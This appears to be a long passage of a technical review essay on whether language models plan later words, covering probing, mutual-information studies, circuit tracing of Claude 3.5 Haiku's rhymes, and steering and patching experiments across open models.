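|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% |
| Copied activations | 0.43 | 43% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% |

Five tokens of the real paragraph gave a similarity of 0.50, so the activations at the break were about as informative as those five tokens. The activations contained the subject more reliably than the details. Only 3% of the paragraphs generated from the linear map and 15% of those from the copied activations shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 17% for five real tokens.

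Some of this information is about the next token, because copying every layer includes the last one, which encodes the prediction of the paragraph's first word. The prompts also described the topics to cover, if only vaguely, so the activations may have contained a topic from the prompt rather than one the model had selected.

Pochinkov and colleagues also looked at when the next paragraph's topic appears in the activations. They had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on different subjects, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture, and copied activations from the tokens around the break. Text decoded from the tokens before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. This rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is fairly myopic and forms its plan for a paragraph just as that paragraph begins. That may be true, but the method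 could miss a topic that the model was storing for later, because activations copied from the middle of a sentence will probably make a model finish that sentence, whatever else they contain.

Activations were less informative about a whole document. A linear map from activations at the end of the prompt to an outline of the response matched the subject at least moderately well in 54% of cases, but recovered at least minimal details in only 24%.

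### How far ahead the information reaches

A probe's score depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the activations contain. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring how much two sets of activations have in common. They trained an auxiliary network to compress all the activations on a prompt, except those in the last layer, into a single code from a fixed list. They did the same for the last-layer vector at each token the model went on to write. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

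I(A; B) = sum of p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. The first was to continue sentences from an invented grammar. The mutual information between the code for the prompt and the model's output was highest for the first token the model wrote, and had dropped to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later.

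The second task was to find a path between two nodes of a graph, given a shuffled list of its connections. On short paths, with two nodes between start and goal, the code shared more mutual information with the second of these nodes than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backward from the goal. On longer paths, with four nodes in between, the mutual information stayed fairly high throughout. How far ahead a model's activations carry information about its outputs therefore seems to depend on what the task requires.

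Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. For the problems a model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct path that the model did not write and about the decoy. They divided the first amount by the second:

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.6 | 92% | 1.5 | 60% |
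| Several tokens | 6.3 | 88% | 1.8 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the activations contained information about a correct answer that the model never gave. Training on several tokens at once helped on long paths, but the two kinds of training did not differ consistently across the tasks.

This method's result still depends on something learned, because the auxiliary network determines which differences between activations survive compression. The code for the prompt also covers every position and includes early layers, which mostly reflect the input tokens, so it could share information with later outputs simply because both depend on the prompt. Because mutual information is an average over many prompts, it can't show what a model is doing on any one of them.

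### From decodable to planned

In the experiments with unused paths, the activations carried information about a continuation that the model could have written but didn't. Finding a continuation in a model's activations therefore doesn't establish that the model plans to write it.

A predictable future can also make a plan unnecessary, as in Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Mutual information is correctly zero in this case because the future never varies. But suppose half the texts start at 0 and half at 1, and the model always adds 2. The current activations reveal which kind of text it is, so they share exactly one bit with every later number, even though the model needs only the previous number to write the next one.

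Li and colleagues found that a probe could use the activations of one version of Llama 2 to predict text that another version wrote. A model can't have been planning another model's output, so the probe must have relied on information that both models could get from the text.

Sharing weights across positions can also make information about later outputs decodable. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences that began with random tokens and continued with repetitions of the most frequent one. During the random part, the most frequent token so far does not help predict the next token, but it is a good guide to what the model will write later. They used myopic training, which does not reward pre-caching, and compared models that used the same weights for both parts of the sequence with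 models that used separate weights. Probes recovered the most frequent token better when the weights were shared, so some of the information was present only because the same computation was useful at other positions.

Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment, which used the same animal task, most directly challenges Dong and colleagues' interpretation. Their probes did well on Llama-3-8B but less consistently on the Qwen-3 models, with F1 scores near 0.6 for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions and below 0.5 for the others. Replacing the activations at a prompt's last token with those from another prompt rarely produced the other prompt's animal, and in more than 70% of stories the animal didn't change.

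A plan stored only at that token would have changed with it, so this is strong evidence against such a plan in most of these stories. It doesn't rule out a plan stored at several positions, but Hanna and Ameisen doubt there was one, because the sentences did little to prepare for a particular animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and many other animals would fit equally well. The model could have waited until the noun was due and picked an animal that suited the story.

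One argument for the planning interpretation is that the probes predicted responses much better than the models did. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate how long their answer would be, or which animal they would choose, before writing it. Base models did about as well as random guessing or worse, and chat models did only slightly better. If the activations contain information about the coming response that the model can't report, that information might be a plan.

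I don't think the gap shows this. The probes were trained on many prompts paired with the model's responses, whereas the models had at most a few examples in the prompt. A person who had studied the same pairs might also beat the model's own estimates without seeing its activations. The evidence would be stronger if a probe on the model's own activations also outperformed an equally well-trained probe on a different model reading the same prompt. That would suggest the activations contain information specific to the model that writes the response, though researchers would still have to change that information to find out whether the model uses it.

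### Does the decoded direction leave the output unchanged?

Even if a model uses the information a probe finds, the probe's success doesn't show that this information is output-null. The probe is trained only to predict the later property, so it can learn any direction that helps, including ones that strongly affect the next token, such as the representation of "accountant" that raises the probability of "an".

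Nor is it enough to check how the output responds to a change along the probe's own direction. Suppose a model stores a signal s about a later word in one coordinate, along with some noise n, and a second coordinate contains the same noise:

first coordinate = s + n

second coordinate = n

The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which leaves s. If the current output depends on the sum of the two coordinates, moving along the probe's direction doesn't change it, because the first coordinate rises by as much as the second falls. The direction therefore looks output-null. But the model stores s only in the first coordinate, so removing s changes the sum and therefore the output.

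Training a second probe on the next-token probabilities would not settle whether the activations contain something that the output does not reveal. The unembedding has almost no exact null space, so the full list of probabilities, at high enough precision, determines nearly everything in the normalized final vector. If the second probe predicted the later word less well than a probe on the activations, the reason could be that the information is harder to extract from the probabilities.

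A better test changes the information itself. A researcher could take the part of an activation that represents the later word, replace it with the corresponding part from a prompt that leads to a different word, and then measure two effects:

present effect = divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the change

later effect = change in the later word's probability, with the words in between held fixed

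Changing an output-null plan should have almost no effect on the model's current output but a clear effect on its later outputs. Random changes of the same size would show how large each effect is by chance. No single later token determines a property such as response length, so the researcher would have to let the model write many complete responses and compare them.

None of these decoding studies measured both effects for the information they decoded. Hanna and Ameisen's replacement tested the later effect, but it couldn't isolate a plan from the current output. They replaced the activations at every layer for the last token of the prompt, which also replaced the model's next-token prediction with the other prompt's.

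## What did circuit tracing find when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhymes?

The best-known evidence that a language model uses information about a later word, and doesn't just contain it, comes from rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a couplet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to improvise, writing most of the line freely and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

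### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. It begins with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the feed-forward networks of all the layers together instead of one at a time. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one:

feature activity at layer k = threshold(encoder for k × residual vector at k)

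imitated output at layer m = sum over all k up to m of (decoder from k to m × feature activity at k)

The threshold function sets weak activity to zero. Because training penalizes active features, only about 235 of the 30 million features in the largest transcoder for Haiku were active per token on average. That transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The researchers then replace the feed-forward networks with the transcoder and keep the original attention heads. This "replacement model" is not very accurate by itself. In tests on an 18-layer research model, its top choice of next token matched the original's on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original networks. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization scales at their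 values from the original run. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may still respond differently from the original if something changes.

Freezing these parts makes the effect of one feature (s) on another (t) easy to calculate:

effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of the effects on it. An attribution graph draws these effects as arrows from the input tokens, through the features, to one output token. Separate nodes stand for the errors. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the parts with little influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, which takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

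Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers change features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They can suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual activity, or inject one they found on another prompt. During these tests they hold the attention weights at their original values, so the results include changes in what the heads copy but not in where they attend.

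### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt was a request for a rhyming couplet and included the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku picked the most probable token at each step and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit back from "rabbit" and found important parts of it at the newline between the two lines. They had expected two paths, one for words that rhyme and one for words that make sense, that met at the end of the second line. Features at "it" represented the sounds "eet", "it" and "et", and they activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then activated other features at the end of that line that promote the word itself.

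The model seems to commonly store information on newlines. In several other tasks, Lindsey and colleagues found important information on newlines, periods and other punctuation. They also found that earlier positions in a graph usually contributed only through the earlier layers. This fits the argument that a plan is useful only if it enters the residual stream before the layers where later positions read it.

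### Changing the planned word

Suppressing the planned-word features at the newline, or injecting others, strongly affected the probability of the last word. To test whether the position mattered, the researchers went through the tokens one at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature they had found in a different poem. This changed the model's prediction for the last word only at the newline.

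The model did not rewrite the line in these tests, so the effect had to reach the last word through attention, not through different words earlier in the line.

The same features also influenced the middle of the line. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit". This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

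In further tests, the model rewrote the whole second line 500 times per experiment, changing its structure to suit the new ending. With "rabbit" suppressed, it could write a line ending in "habit". With "green" injected, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The later part of the circuit therefore seems to steer the line toward the planned word, whether or not that word rhymes.

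Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem about a reader's boxes of books continued "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so they may have counted close synonyms.

This result shows that the model can write toward a word that the researchers placed at the newline, but not how often the model places one there itself. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan.

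### How strong is the evidence?

The injection test covered 25 poems, but the position test used only one. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) separates the claim into three parts: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features there represent the planned word. The first part alone is compatible with improvisation, because a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment might also respond at only one position, just before the rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds that Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often the newline was decisive in other poems. Studies of open models have since produced conflicting results.

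Jacopin points out that the original paper doesn't give the steering strength for the position test. This matters because an unnaturally strong injection could make the model use information in a way it normally wouldn't. In another of the paper's experiments, changing a request for an antonym into one for a synonym took six times the feature's natural activity. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about the model's ordinary behavior than injecting "green", because the model had activated "rabbit" on its own.

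The examples are also unrepresentative. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the paper presents successes. The couplet is therefore good evidence that planning can happen, but a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

The graphs hold the attention weights fixed, so they can't explain why heads at the end of the line attended to the newline.

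Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, the attention score between two positions is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. They used this breakdown to study how Haiku finds a name that appeared earlier and how it picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Applied to the couplet, the same analysis could show which features at the end of the line cause the attention heads to retrieve the plan.

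The replacement model may also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the real model's. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. But the two models' responses to changes diverged considerably over several layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows one way this can happen, using a small model of logical operations whose true circuit was known. Suppose a model computes B from A and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this as two separate one-step computations, A to B and A to C, which give the same output but hide that C was computed from B. The usual penalty on active features can encourage such shortcuts. The graph for "rabbit" could therefore omit steps between the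 sound of "it" and the planned word. This wouldn't undermine the main interventions, because they changed the real model's output.

### Is the plan invisible?

At the newline, the plan is invisible in the weakest sense. The model represents "rabbit" seven words before writing it, and nothing in the text reveals this. But by the fourth word, the plan is helping to produce "like", so someone who could see all the probabilities might notice that a comparison had become more likely, though they probably couldn't tell that it would involve a rabbit.

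To test whether the plan is also absent from the current output, researchers would have to compare the probabilities for the first word of the line with and without the "rabbit" features. Lindsey and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their sample of successful injections does show how some lines began:

| End of the poem's first line | Original start | Start with "green" | Start with "rabbit" |
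|---|---|---|---|
| light | Illuminating | Upon | Illuminating |
| fall | Nature's | And | Soft |
| delight | Stacked | Shelves | Filled |
| Claude | Whose | Who | Who |

The first word changed in seven of the eight injected lines. This suggests that a planned word can influence the output immediately, but comparing first words isn't a reliable test. The model can begin a line in many ways, so two samples might differ even without an injection. The researchers also selected these examples, and an injected word that doesn't fit the poem may change the beginning more than the model's own plan would. The one line that kept its first word doesn't show that the plan had no effect on that word, because its probability could have changed without the word being replaced.

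In Jacopin's small open models, by contrast, the injected word usually appeared right after the newline, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. None of Haiku's eight lines begins with "green" or "rabbit", so although the injection may have affected the first word, it didn't simply make the model write the planned word immediately.

In the position test, injecting the "green" feature at the token just before the rhyme did not make "green" more likely as the next word, as it should have if the feature directly promoted that word. The feature is active when the word "green" appears in a text, even misspelled, so it may represent the word without prompting the model to write it. This is another hint of an output-null direction. However, the test tracked the prediction of one word, not the whole distribution, and the same direction could affect the output at the newline.

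The results also don't show whether the plan lies in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The transcoder's features have known output vectors, which researchers could compare with the unembedding's singular directions, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison. In a later joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in the original model. Transcoder training preserves information but not necessarily its geometry, so a few features may not reveal the full subspace that a plan occupies.

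The position test already covers the harder half of an output-null test, since it changed the model's activity at the newline, kept the line fixed and measured the effect on the last word. The other half only requires measuring how the same change affects the model's prediction at the newline, where it chooses "His". Many endings would suit a line that begins with "His", so removing "rabbit" might hardly affect that choice.

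## Do other models plan their rhymes, and why do the studies disagree?

Five studies have looked for planning in open models, mostly with the kind of couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed. Most of their measurements are compatible, but their conclusions seem to conflict because the researchers tested different positions in the text and meant different things by planning. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues gave a 2-billion-parameter model the couplet about the carrot and concluded that it improvised.

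### Choosing "a" or "an"

The simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts like the one about the accountant. Every model chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was the right article, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" that often when "an" was right. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between.

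The smaller models sometimes failed even though they could work out the answer. On a similar task, which required choosing between "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could calculate the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". On the article task, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer active features for the noun when they failed than when they succeeded. Boosting such features helps, so these models seem to have the mechanism but not activate it reliably.

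The features for "accountant" might promote "an" directly through the unembedding, with no intermediate step. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the planning features' influence therefore passes through other features that promote "a" or "an".

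A Spanish version, in which the model had to choose between "el" and "la", was less successful. The features for the planned noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma3 27B. They asked the model how many keys were left after someone lost 4 out of 7, and had it complete "Now there". Steering at the question mark toward the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering had changed the number as well as the verb. This prompt was unusually responsive, though, since steering produced "1" only 9% of the time across the test questions whose answer was 3.

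### The last word or the newline?

Rhymes are a harder test because the rhyming word comes several words later. In Haiku, changing the planned word had an effect only when the change was made at the newline between the two lines. Most open models behave differently.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made steering vectors from 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight", and applied each vector at a single token. In all 23 models, steering at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme toward the vector's sound. Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

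Ma and Rui found much the same pattern with activation patching in 14 models. In a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright", they replaced the activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "fear". If that token determined the rhyme, the model should write something like "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, with 20 samples for each of five pairs of lines.

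| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui got different results from probing activations and from replacing them. In the largest model of each family, their probes predicted the coming rhyme word better from the newline than from the first token of the second line. But replacing the newline's activations had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama-3 70B, so these models didn't seem to use the information the probes found there.

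In Gemma-3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the first line's last word to the newline partway through the layers. Replacing the last word's activations at a single layer worked well in the early layers, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30. The effect of replacing the newline's activations rose at about the same point and peaked at layer 33, where the second line took the new rhyme in 63% of cases (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

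Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what these heads copied from the last word to the newline, the second line took the new rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the peak effect. Doing the same with five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

However, the model can also get the rhyme from the last word. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the newline or the last word in Gemma3 27B, the model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well. It failed only when they blocked both. Perhaps the model usually relies on the newline and uses the last word only if the newline is unavailable. That would explain why putting a false rhyme at the newline disrupts the model much more than blocking attention to it.

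### A correction about small models

In April 2026, Jacopin reported that the Haiku result also held in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word, repeating this at each token. In Gemma, the probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 0.457, but only when the intervention was at the last token of the prompt.

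Jacopin originally called this token the planning site. According to a July correction, the token isn't equivalent to Haiku's newline, because the model is about to write the rhyme at that point. By then, tests had found that the newline had no effect on the rhyme in these models.

Those tests appear in Jacopin's September paper, which covers four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Even randomly chosen features mostly had their largest effect at the last token, though it was much smaller than the effect of the features that weren't chosen at random. A spike at the last token is therefore weak evidence of planning.

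Jacopin also ended the prompts at the newline, so the model had to write the whole last line. Injecting "around" at the newline made Gemma 2 2B start 703 of 720 lines with that word, but didn't redirect the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

These injections could have missed a plan because Jacopin chose features whose output directions matched particular words, and those features tended to promote the words immediately. The Haiku researchers instead traced backward from the rhyme to the features that caused it.

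Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on features. Jacopin used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which the fourth line had to rhyme with. Replacing all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the newline with those from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%, so any effect in this model must be very small.

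The newline's activations differed between the two poems, so some information about the last word had reached it. That information did not determine the rhyme, which was also true of Ma and Rui's larger Qwen and Llama models. Jacopin describes the Haiku result as "not recovered" in small models rather than refuted, and the patching test covered only one model.

### Does ordinary steering work in small models?

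Jacopin's April paper also seemed to contradict Maar and colleagues on method. Jacopin tried six ways to change Gemma 2 2B's rhymes, including steering with average differences and activation patching. None made the target word the model's top prediction. Jacopin concluded that planning was invisible without the right transcoder features, but the July correction limited this claim to the six methods tested.

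The two groups were attempting different things:

- **Position:** Jacopin intervened just before the rhyme was due, whereas Maar and colleagues had their most reliable results at the last word of the previous line.
- **Target:** Jacopin wanted a particular word. Maar and colleagues accepted any word with the right sound.
- **Score:** Jacopin counted only top predictions. As the paper itself points out, a method could raise a word's probability from one in a hundred million to 0.48 and still score zero.

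Jacopin's six methods also left the natural rhyme in place, so the new word had to compete with it.

Ma and Rui's results support those of Maar and colleagues. Replacing activations at the last word changed the rhyme in 37% of samples from Gemma-3 1B and 59% from Llama-3 1B. It had little effect in the two smallest Qwen models, perhaps because they often fail to rhyme.

In September, Jacopin tried Maar and colleagues' steering on three small models, with mixed results. The steering cut Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, but weaker steering raised Gemma 2 2B's by 20 percentage points. Jacopin notes that the steering vectors ranged in length from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying each by 1.5 disturbs some models more than others.

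This test probably didn't use the method's best settings. Jacopin steered at the last token of the prompt, in a layer about 80% of the way through the model. Maar and colleagues had searched every layer for the best result and found that steering at the last word of the line usually worked in earlier layers. On the current evidence, ordinary steering can change which sound most small models rhyme with, but nobody has shown that it can reliably select a particular word.

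### Do the words before the rhyme prepare for it?

A model could represent the rhyme sound it needs and still write most of the line without using it. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from second lines that models had written, then showed the models these shortened lines without the first line of the couplet. For example, a model might have to supply the next word after seeing only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had chosen those words to lead up to "trick", it should supply a word with that rhyme more often than chance.

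All 23 models planned their rhymes. When steered toward a new rhyme sound, they also wrote lines that led back to that sound about as often as unsteered lines led back to their own.

Part of this effect could come from the topic. A couplet whose first line ends in "night" may go on to mention stars or darkness, which would make "light" a likely ending even without the rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because the first lines of their couplets suggested a different ending. But a steering vector made from lines about night and light may carry some of their meaning as well as their rhyme.

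Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in Qwen-3. They collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted the rhyme features from another couplet. The model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so those features influenced the later word.

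The steering also changed the middle of the line, but the new words suited the new rhyme no better than the original ones did. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then had the model complete them while they continued to steer. The model produced the new rhyme equally often for both sets of lines.

This test may be less sensitive than Maar and colleagues' because the steering stayed on and supplied the rhyme regardless of the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the words leading up to the rhyme could suggest it, which would make a small amount of preparation easier to detect.

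Both studies suggest that any preparation comes late in the line. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it favored "sun and rain" over "every trick", but the beginning of the line stayed the same. Hanna and Ameisen found features in some couplets that promoted "night" shortly before the model wrote "in the night", but features of this kind appeared in only a small minority of couplets. When the researchers activated such features in children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

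Nainani and colleagues found no preparation in the one couplet they analyzed in detail. Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it. The circuit for that word combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab". The rhyme seems to have come from these two cues at the last moment.

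The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 tasks it could solve and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 fit neither category clearly. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element. When the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, features for the "1" that it would write eight tokens later were already active. When these features were suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

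### Storing a plan or fetching a constraint

Hanna and Ameisen traced how the larger Qwen-3 models produce a rhyme. In their example, the model follows the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

1. At the end of the first line, features represent the sound "-ayed".
2. The model writes the first part of the second line with little sign of planning.
3. Partway through, features that recognize the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
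4. These make attention heads look back to the end of the first line and copy the sound.
5. The copied sound raises the probability of words that rhyme, and the model writes "laid".

Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads attended to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they affected the prediction only at a few points, usually near the end. Maar and colleagues then ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. Feed-forward networks in the later layers turned the copied information into predictions of particular words.

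Whether this is planning depends on whether a plan must involve a choice. The sound "-ayed" comes from a word already in the text. It limits how the next line can end, but the model doesn't have to decide on an ending until it gets there. A person could write a couplet the same way, by looking back at the previous line when a rhyme was due. In Haiku, by contrast, the features at the newline represented "rabbit", one of several words that would have rhymed, so the model had already begun to favor a particular ending.

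Hanna and Ameisen count the "-ayed" features as forward planning because changing them changes the later rhyme. But almost any earlier word that affects a later one would meet that test. Replacing all the activations at "fright" with those at "fear" is nearly the same as editing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that. Interventions at the last word therefore show that a model uses the rhyme constraint, but not that it has chosen an ending.

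To show that a model has chosen a particular rhyming word, researchers would have to change which word it writes while keeping the rhyme sound the same. Maar and colleagues did a small experiment of this kind at the newline. They made steering vectors from a handful of couplets that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", then applied them to a line ending in "tight". Steering changed the frequency of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

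This is some evidence that the newline in Gemma3 27B can carry more than a sound. But the first lines were written to suggest one word or the other, so the vector may have changed the topic and affected the ending only indirectly. Ma and Rui's experiments can't show whether the newline carries more than a sound, because they changed the rhyme sound along with the word. The five attention heads they identified may only copy the rhyme constraint from one token to the next.

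In Gemma2 9B, one sparse autoencoder feature is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active on the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second, when the model no longer needs the rhyme. This suggests that Gemma2 9B stores the rhyme sound at the newline for later use, though the feature represents the sound and not a chosen word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active on newlines at all.

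The distinction matters for hidden plans because anyone who has read the first line can work out what the second has to rhyme with, even though the fetched constraint may have no effect on the output for most of the line. Only the choice of a particular word would be hidden from the reader.

### Comparing the five studies

| Study | Models | Method | Position tested | What would show planning | Verdict |
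|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Transcoder features | Before the article; end of the first line | A representation causes a later word and prepares the text for it | Plans articles at 14B; little preparation for rhymes |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steering | Last word and newline | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line leads up to it | All models plan |
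| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Probes and patching | Last word and newline | Replacing activations redirects the rhyme | Newline matters only in Gemma-3 27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Sparse-autoencoder features | Any earlier token | Suppression changes the next token and a later one, and removes the planned word | Improvises the rhyme; plans in some code |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B–2.6B | Transcoder features and patching | Every prompt token, then the newline | Changing the newline redirects the rhyme | No plan found at the newline |

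A single hypothetical model could lead to all five conclusions if it stored the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line, retrieved it three words before the end of the second, and picked a short phrase to fit.

The model would pass Maar and colleagues' tests, because steering at the last word would change its rhyme and the final phrase would lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen would find forward planning, but there might be too little backward planning for them to detect. Ma and Rui and Jacopin would find that the newline had no effect. Nainani and colleagues would find improvisation for most of the line, because suppressing the rhyme wouldn't change the next token until the model had fetched the rhyme.

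However, differences in definition and position can't fully explain why the studies disagree. When researchers apply the same test to all the models, changes at the newline affect Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B but not most other open models.

### Does planning grow with scale?

Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models were better at both forward and backward planning, but that forward planning improved first. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own mechanism. For example, choosing an article and setting up a rhyme use different circuits. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has run out of simpler ways to reduce its loss, and may start with very common cases, such as choosing between "a" and "an".

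Maar and colleagues also found higher planning scores in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones, but all these scores rose with rhyming ability.

Size alone doesn't determine where a model keeps the rhyme. Llama-3 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3 27B, but changing its activations at the newline had almost no effect on the rhyme. Ma and Rui don't know which difference in architecture or training is responsible.

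Instruction tuning may improve a model's choice of plan more than its ability to form one. Nainani and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma-2-2B the same 24 programming tasks as the tuned version. It solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. The base model often did plan, but sometimes toward the wrong token. In one task, it had features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from an incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

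Comparisons between models also depend on the quality of the tools. In Jacopin's experiments, the strongest effects differed by more than six orders of magnitude and varied more with the transcoder than with the model. With matched transcoders, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model responded more strongly than the 1.7-billion one. Jacopin proposes using activation patching, which needs no transcoder, to find the smallest model that reproduces the full Haiku result. Ma and Rui's work makes Gemma-3 27B an obvious candidate, but researchers would still have to show that its newline holds a chosen word and not just a sound.

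## Has any experiment shown a plan that leaves the current output unchanged?

No experiment has shown this yet. It would have to establish that the model has a representation now, that this representation causes a later output, and that removing it leaves the current next-token distribution unchanged. Experiments on rhymes established the first two in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3 27B, but the researchers didn't report whether removing the representation changed the current distribution.

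Wu and colleagues come close with a small transformer trained to add up sines. It stored values where they could not affect its readout, but these were inputs to a later sum rather than outputs the model had already determined.

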